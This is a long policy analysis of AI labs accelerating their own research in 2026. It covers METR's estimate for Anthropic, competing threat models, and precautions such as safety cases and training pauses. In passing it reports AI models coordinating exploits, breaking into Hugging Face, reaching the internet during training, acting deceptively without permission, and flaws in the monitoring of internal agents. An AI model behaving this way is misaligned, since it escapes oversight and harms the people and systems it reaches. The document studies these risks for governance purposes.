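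METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence. Most of the team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were now getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company can speed up its progress without help from AI, most obviously by buying chips faster. METR had expected any marked acceleration to require a large increase in some input, because research gets harder and progress depends so much on growing compute. It therefore looked at how fast Anthropic's training compute had grown, and is confident that this growth had not sped up enough to explain the change. Training compute may still have been growing quickly, but steady growth would explain only the old rate of progress, not a doubling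 of that rate.

That still leaves hiring, ideas people had without AI, and AI itself. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would now be advancing at about 1.2 times its old rate. The 80% figure is much less well supported than the 1.9, because METR reached it by judgement, partly from evidence it can't show, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

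METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

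Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence of the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because publication would spread the acceleration METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and nobody outside the company can tell which ones were necessary.

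Some facts about the process count in METR's favour and some against. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, and it kept control of its conclusions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't confirming what they already believed.

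### Why METR distrusts the 12-fold figure

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls. They said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the figure was about half that.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people voted by clicking on emoji, with little effort. METR's other reason, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that one person's improvement is not the same as a speed-up of the whole company. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

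METR has also seen how wrong such estimates can be. In a randomised trial in 2025, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well and allowed AI on only some of the tasks. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

That trial used models from early 2025, so its 19% figure is now weak evidence about current AI. The trial still provides some evidence about self-reports, since skilled people were judging their own work just after doing it. METR also warns in a later survey that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

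Better experiments have become harder to run. METR's follow-up trial, reported in February 2026, probably lacked data on the most active users of AI. Programmers who expected a lot from the tools had become less willing to take part on its terms, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Trials like this can therefore underestimate the effect of AI once that effect becomes large.

The 12-fold answer and the doubling could both be right. In the invented example, thinking and computing count equally, λ is 0.6 and the chips stay the same. Making every researcher 12 times as productive would then speed up progress by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. Nobody has measured those exponents at Anthropic, so this match isn't evidence for either number. The example only shows that making researchers much more productive may speed up a company's progress far less if they have to wait for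 experiments.

### Just under two

Anthropic had been publishing lower figures than METR's. Its public Risk Report in August reported a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and Anthropic still did not claim a sustained doubling. The system card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

METR's figure is 1.9 rather than 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The August statement is more awkward, because METR read the private version of that report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have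 been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The distinction matters because acceleration is a warning sign under Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and its position under the policy.

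An exact threshold is hard to apply when estimates are as uncertain as METR's. If equally reasonable assumptions can move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, a company can usually justify an estimate just below two. A rule could avoid this by requiring precautions as soon as a doubling is plausible. Such a rule would have required them in August.

### A year's warning becomes six months

Suppose a developer expects its models to reach a dangerous level of hacking skill in 12 months at the old rate. If progress on that skill now runs 1.9 times as fast, they will reach it in 12/1.9, or about 6.3 months. The other estimates give different dates:

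| Rate compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Time until the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative calculations | 10.9 months |
| 1.4 | All developers' models together | 8.6 months |
| 1.5 | Lower end of the 95% interval | 8.0 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 6.3 months |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the 95% interval | 4.3 months |

Suppose a dangerous capability is twelve months away at the old rate of AI progress. A safeguard that takes ten months to build would be ready two months before it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the same safeguard would be almost four months late. AI may help people build some safeguards faster, particularly software, but it does much less to speed up new laws.

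Testing schedules have the same problem. Tests at fixed intervals give less protection as research speeds up, because more progress happens between them. A company that tests for dangerous skills every six months would now have more than 11 months of progress, at the old rate, between tests. To allow no more progress between tests than before, it would have to test about every three months.

The table also assumes that the new rate stays constant. METR saw no sign of a limit in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times. It also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling of the rate alone can't support that, because it could equally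 be a single step up that fades as research gets harder. To tell the two apart, we would need to see whether the rate keeps rising after AI's share of the work stops growing, or at least over several more generations of models.

### Engineering without judgement

The index mostly measures tasks with answers that a computer or another model can check. Reinforcement learning works best on those tasks, so scores on them may rise much faster than models' ability to do work with no clear answer. METR gives this as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

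Much research work has no clear answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI handles such work by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

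Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges' standard was demanding because they knew the subject as only its own researchers could. Even so, the pattern fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". If people still have to choose the right question and recognise a bad answer, that work limits the speed-up, as in the example of the researcher who spends half the day programming.

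Sceptics can draw a different kind of evidence from OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which Ramez Naam reads as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). If newer models are no better at the research itself, one step in the feedback loop is missing. However, his reading concerns another company, and models can save researchers a lot of time on programming without improving on a test of complete research tasks.

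Mowshowitz concedes that, without the unreleased models, one could make the more modest argument that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued as before. Sceptics who argued this in the summer were reasoning well from the public data.

How much these objections matter depends on the danger. Hacking consists largely of tasks that a computer can check, so faster progress on only those tasks would still bring dangerous hacking skill sooner. The same progress is weaker evidence that AI will sooner be able to help make biological weapons, because much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work that no benchmark in the index can measure. The objections are strong for recursive self-improvement, which would require the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

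### Four minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer et al., 2025) proposed four precautions for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. METR's figures suggest Anthropic has reached that point.

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does much of that work.
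2. They should be able to detect internal AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from automated research.
4. They should protect their critical software against theft, by insiders as well as outsiders, if rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

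The second has the most direct support from events. OpenAI's models in training had already used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, and OpenAI noticed because of an outage. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version of the system in place up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

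The third would partly solve the redaction problem. Anthropic fears that rivals would learn from the evidence, but a government office can read a confidential report without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena METR's full report. But a government would need staff who could interpret the evidence, since METR's specialists and Anthropic's own researchers were still unsure how to fit it together after eleven weeks.

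Human review becomes harder as AI automates more of the research. People can read a few important changes to a training process, but they can't read eight times as much code with the same care. If they leave the checking to another model, they have to know whether that model is reliable, and it may share the faults of the model it checks. A company could reserve certain decisions for people, such as changes to the safety tests, but its research would then speed up less.

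The four measures would make people more likely to notice a dangerous acceleration, but none of them limits how fast a company may go. Other proposals would slow the acceleration itself, such as a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build its successor.

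## Which pathways do experts put first, and why do they disagree?

Requiring companies to wait before they use a new model to build the next one makes sense as a first priority only if research inside companies is the most dangerous pathway. Many experts would start elsewhere. Few publish an explicit ranking, so the best guide to their priorities is what they would control first. Some would limit large training runs, while others would regulate the whole company, keep model weights from spreading, or concentrate on society's defences.

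### Large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt work towards superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the institute's researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the one in California and New York.

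Their strongest argument for limiting training runs is that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can find and count those chips. The draft treaty would also ban clusters outside monitored facilities if they have more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which are worth about $500,000.

The limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match what a run of 10²⁴ can do now in a little over four years. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

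Researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance also focus on large computing jobs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider jobs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, in deployment as well as development. Checking smaller jobs would take more precise methods and might intrude on people's own computers. But they acknowledge that a frontier model could be dangerous even when run at a smaller scale. They add that inspecting a company's public products wouldn't reveal private uses, such as cyber attacks or unsafe research.

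Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that the size of a pre-training run is a proxy for what they would ideally restrict, which is all dangerous development and deployment. They think nobody understands the dangers well enough to make that broader restriction workable. They expect size to become an inadequate proxy, because much of the danger will probably come from post-training or from running existing models. Their focus on pre-training is therefore evidence about what inspectors can check, but only weak evidence about which activity is most dangerous.

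Even the practical advantage may shrink, because a regulator with a fixed threshold would have more models to watch every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 81 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 with more than 10²⁵.

### Does the danger have to pass through pre-training first?

A limit on pre-training could in principle block every other pathway at once, because nobody can fine-tune, steal or misuse a model that was never trained. This works only until someone trains a dangerous model. After that, people can improve, copy or use the model without another large training run.

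If the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations took effect tomorrow, people would still have copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5×10²⁴ operations to train by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Fine-tuning it with 0.1% of that compute, which is within the usual range given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), would take 5×10²¹ operations, half the level at which the draft treaty starts to require approval for training runs. Improving the model's scaffold would require no training.

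Scher and colleagues accept that timing matters, and say the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because otherwise governments would have to control inference too, which is more invasive. They say it also has to come before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI research, since that AI could find more efficient algorithms to make up for limits on hardware.

In November 2025 they described current AI applications as safe. Ten months later, OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating for cyber skill. If the rating is right, limiting pre-training is no longer enough to prevent dangerous hacking. Astra's weights are closed, so a government could still control its use through OpenAI, but that would stop working if someone stole the weights or published an equally capable model. The argument for acting on pre-training first is stronger for dangers that models don't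 yet pose, such as loss of control to a much more capable system.

### The whole developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI, regardless of each model's properties. As an example of a duty triggered by a model's properties, they give SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and the smaller o1-mini. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in programming and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

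*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes a related objection that enough inference could make a model below a compute threshold as capable as those above it. The main limit at the time was that many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain inference budget. That limit has since weakened, as AISI found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. One suggested remedy is a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference.

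Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model, so a lower threshold still wouldn't address them. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its tests, yet the two together could pose a serious risk. Someone could also steal the company's training methods and build a powerful model elsewhere, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where one failed process can suddenly make a safe product risky.

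They give the example of a rule that might require any company spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development to report new dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Nobody would then have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The spending threshold also avoids a bad incentive, because a company regulated only after finding a dangerous capability would have a reason not to look for one. SB 53 partly follows this approach, since its strictest duties depend on revenue as well as compute. But a laboratory with few sales could spend billions and stay below the revenue threshold.

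The main weakness of this approach is that dangerous skills may spread beyond large companies. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues assumed an attacker who had less than $36 to improve an open model, and no spending threshold for developers would cover such a person. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. They still think the most advanced developers would need separate rules, because their newest systems may be dangerous in ways that older ones aren't.

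Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, agrees that training thresholds are necessary but insufficient, and looks for ways to control inference. Of 20 possible methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting it, 15 already have some supporting commercial technology. None is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

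### Research inside companies, or the spread of weights?

The case for putting internal research first is that it speeds up the other pathways and leaves less time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues' four minimum safeguards and Mowshowitz's call for Congress to obtain METR's full report both reflect this concern. Internal research also exposes a gap in compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a regulated model that discovers a much more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a model below the threshold. A regulator would have to decide whether to regulate the second model too because the first helped create it.

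The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI research will produce a sudden break. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI development already relies heavily on AI and that AI's role in that work will probably keep growing gradually. The doubling that METR later found at Anthropic could be one step in a gradual process, so it doesn't settle the question.

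People who put the spread of weights first worry that nobody can bring escaped models back under control, a concern that Anderljung and colleagues and the International AI Safety Report also raise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so restrictions would have to become ever stricter to keep working. They also think relying on restrictions leaves society badly exposed if one model leaks. That is a good argument for preparing defences, but a much weaker one for publishing a dangerous model before they exist.

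### Use and defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would start with use and defences. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect capabilities to keep increasing, but think people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. A company can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, and install automatic shut-offs. They also expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions.

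The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because OpenAI's models gained access that nobody had chosen to give them. But better isolation of the test environment could have prevented it. The incident suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such controls matter but may be too confident that organisations will implement them correctly.

On deliberate misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email may look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but email filters and browser warnings can stop a phishing attack whoever wrote the message. In biology, they would concentrate on restricting dangerous materials and screening orders for them.

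They expect AI's economic effects to be slow, because businesses take years to reorganise around new tools. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that attackers don't face this delay. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new AI capability helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of cyber defence.

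The same essay contains good reasons for doubt. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down leading websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the kind of coordination they recommend. A limit on AI development would have to bind only a few companies, at least at first, whereas better defences depend on thousands of institutions taking action.

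### The pathways compared

The table below compares the pathways on five criteria. "Measured" means a figure comes from an experiment, test results or a recorded event. "Estimated" means someone calculated or judged it from incomplete data, and "argued" means it rests mainly on reasoning.

| Pathway | Size of gain | Speed | Who can use it | Visibility to outsiders | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
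| Large training runs | About 12 points on a science test per tenfold increase in compute (measured) | Several months per run (estimated) | Five to ten companies in the United States, and some elsewhere (estimated) | Fairly high if governments track chips (argued) | The developer can withhold the model until someone copies it (argued) |
| Enhancements to a finished model | Usually worth more than five times the training compute (estimated) | Eight hours in one study of hacking puzzles (measured) | Many people with access to the model (argued) | Low (argued) | A developer can withdraw a closed model, but the method remains known (argued) |
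| AI research inside companies | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic (estimated) | About a year at Anthropic (estimated) | A few leading developers (argued) | Very low (argued) | A company can stop, but keeps what it has learned (argued) |
| Spread of weights | No new skill, but recipients get all the existing ones (argued) | Less than a week from LLaMA's announcement to the leak (measured) | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware (argued) | High for publication, low for theft (argued) | None (argued) |
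| Use of a closed model | 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus protocol, but no significant effect in a laboratory trial (measured) | Immediate after release (argued) | Anyone the developer accepts as a customer (argued) | Low, though the developer can monitor it (argued) | The developer can close accounts (argued) |

The gains are measured on different scales, so we can't use them to say which pathway is largest. Nearly all the measurements are of size and speed, while the entries on visibility and reversibility are based on reasoning. Some of that reasoning is very strong, such as the reasoning about published weights. It is harder to judge how visible internal research is, because the redactions to METR's study show only how open one company was.

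### Different fears lead to different rankings

Much of the disagreement comes from different threat models. A lone attacker can't pay for a frontier training run, has no access to a company's internal research, and risks being noticed when using a closed model. Someone who mainly fears lone attackers will worry most about open weights, which let attackers avoid monitoring, and then about cheap enhancements. On this view, internal research matters later, when its results reach the public.

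Someone who fears loss of human control has nearly the opposite priorities. They put internal research and large training runs first, because the danger could begin inside the company, before any outsider can use the model. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive catastrophic misuse but might not survive losing control of AI, which helps explain why they would accept a halt lasting decades. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. That result shows how divided experts are about the danger, but it doesn't rank the pathways.

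Theft ranks higher if the threat is a hostile state. A state with its own chips and engineers may not need a published model, but stolen weights or training methods could save it years of work. Ansari found that controls on customers would do little to stop it.

Compromise can't always resolve these differences, because a measure that reduces one danger may increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models can help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour starting with measures that help in either case, such as transparency, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

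People who fear the same attack can still disagree about the facts. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually secure all critical software, but expect a period when AI can attack that software and has not yet helped to protect it. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect disruption, but think society can manage it as it managed earlier waves of cyber attack. To settle this, we would need to know how long the period will last and how much damage attackers can do during it. They disagree more about biological weapons. Scher and colleagues think defence may be infeasible, while Kapoor and Narayanan think controls on materials and equipment can make an attack much harder.

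## When does a threat model justify delaying or restricting work?

Developers can't wait for experts to agree about biological defences before they decide on the next training run. They have to act on incomplete evidence, so a lot depends on who has to prove what. People justify precautions in three main ways:

| Reason for the precaution | What somebody has to show | If the evidence is inconclusive |
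|---|---|---|
| The model has reached a capability threshold | That the model has the dangerous skill | Work continues |
| Nobody can rule out that the model has reached it | That good tests failed to clear the model | Safeguards apply |
| The developer has not shown that the work is safe | The developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Work waits |

### A model has reached a threshold

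OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with this capability, so a High rating can delay a launch. A Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to harm. It also requires safeguards during development, which means the rating can stop a training run. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking in September 2026. By the end of November, it had also rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

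Anthropic has sorted its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg, an ASL-2 model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to block dangerous answers from an ASL-3 model and protect its code better. If it couldn't do so quickly, it had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone the release.

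In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Chief executive Dario Amodei delayed the launch, even though the company was under pressure from competitors and was closing a large funding round. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

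A threshold defines a specific question, and in this case a week was enough to answer it. Other questions, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, take much longer to answer.

METR found that company policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. Those conditions can be vague. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, gave all of them low marks, and found that they generally didn't specify a capability level at which development would pause.

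### Nobody can rule it out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It announced that it could no longer rule out the need for them, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards were meant to keep the model from helping with weapons and to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic still sold the model, and customers with ordinary requests lost little, so weak evidence of danger was enough to justify the precaution.

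OpenAI's precautions for Astra were more burdensome. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking skill in the model. It then extended its strictest monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those 25 days running a Critical model under weaker controls. But we can't infer from this one case how often such suspicions are correct.

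This justification needs a stated standard of proof, because testing can't completely rule out a dangerous capability. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in 30 independent attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 10%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To rule out a rate of 1% with similar confidence, testers need about 300 failures in a row. If a company doesn't say in advance which rate it wants to rule out, it can choose one afterwards to fit its results.

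A standard gives developers a better incentive to test. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards must run enough good tests to clear the model, whereas under a threshold rule it can benefit from running only a few.

### The developer has not shown that the work is safe

A safety case puts the whole burden on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. In that paper, "safe enough" means the system poses no unacceptable risk, rather than no risk.

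A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the model won't attack outside systems. The developer could support this with three further claims:

1. The model can't reach the internet.
2. If it does, a monitor will notice within minutes.
3. Somebody will then stop the run before the model does serious harm.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as attempted escapes by other models, tests with planted misbehaviour, and drills for on-call staff. A reviewer can then attack the weakest claim. In September 2026, the DNS flaw showed that the first claim was false for one of OpenAI's training runs.

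Eight days after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

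The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical guidelines. Developers should clean up training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this recognition passes a set level. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should also use snapshots of the model from the current run to attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

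IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers who run the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

A single veto is a strong rule, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews at each stage. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on his blog thezvi, that full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice, though perhaps still not enough.

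Anthropic accepted this burden before OpenAI did. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

Safety cases can also go out of date. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't carry out a long attack, a better scaffold or a larger token budget may undermine the argument without any new training. An argument based on isolation lasts longer, but it fails once somebody moves the model out of isolation. A framework that accounts for later enhancements would therefore state which changes cancel the safety case, and set a date on which it expires even if none of them occur.

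### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

| Precaution | Extent | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, reported in August | Models breaking out of research systems |
| OpenAI postpones its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same, with stronger hacking skills |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's full cyber skills | A small group of users | Attackers using the model |
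| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models | From 20 September to the end of the month | Agents reaching the internet during training |
| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | That version only | Deception, and actions without permission |
| Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Theft of weights, and poor alignment |
| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of capabilities research | 14 days after training | Recursive self-improvement |
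| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Customers misusing the model |

The August pause was part of a larger overhaul at OpenAI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. Help Net Security reports that automated classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at every token. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

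After the September incident, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. According to InfoCom, the models use an indexed store of saved web pages instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that this would be worthwhile for one company acting alone. He thought cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. Saved pages are cheaper than that, but they can't give a model practice with live services.

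The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear case of a safety precaution. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more willing to go ahead without asking the user. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. Mowshowitz relays both accounts, which are compatible. If Altman is right, withholding the model took much less courage than withholding a good product would have.

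Amodei said Anthropic's delay was meant to give the company time to secure the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff moved to security work and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of another frontier model.

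These precautions apply at different stages because the threats arise at different stages. Anthropic had to improve its security before training the model, since it can't recover stolen weights. It could finish training a model and then restrict access to stop customers from misusing it. Self-improvement starts with use inside the company, so restricting public release would not prevent it. A good threat model helps a developer choose the narrowest restriction that blocks a step the threat depends on.

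### What Amodei wants Congress to require

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a mandatory scheme for frontier developers that covered four risks: biological weapons, cyber attack, loss of control, and automated research and development. Developers would test for these risks, publish the results and answer to an agency "with the authority to act on the results", as Anthropic put it. According to Quartz (2026), the scheme would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the company earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

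In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for going further: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had assigned. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This threat model has an actor, a capability and a date, but Amodei published no calculation for the date.

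On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law with five elements. Diario TI and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describe them:

- Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
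- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next ones for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
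- An agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei's scheme includes an assessment before training and internal use, so a regulator could act before a dangerous model exists. This would be a substantial change from California's current law, which doesn't require anybody's approval for either. But he proposes no values for the thresholds, so it's hard to tell how often the regulator would act.

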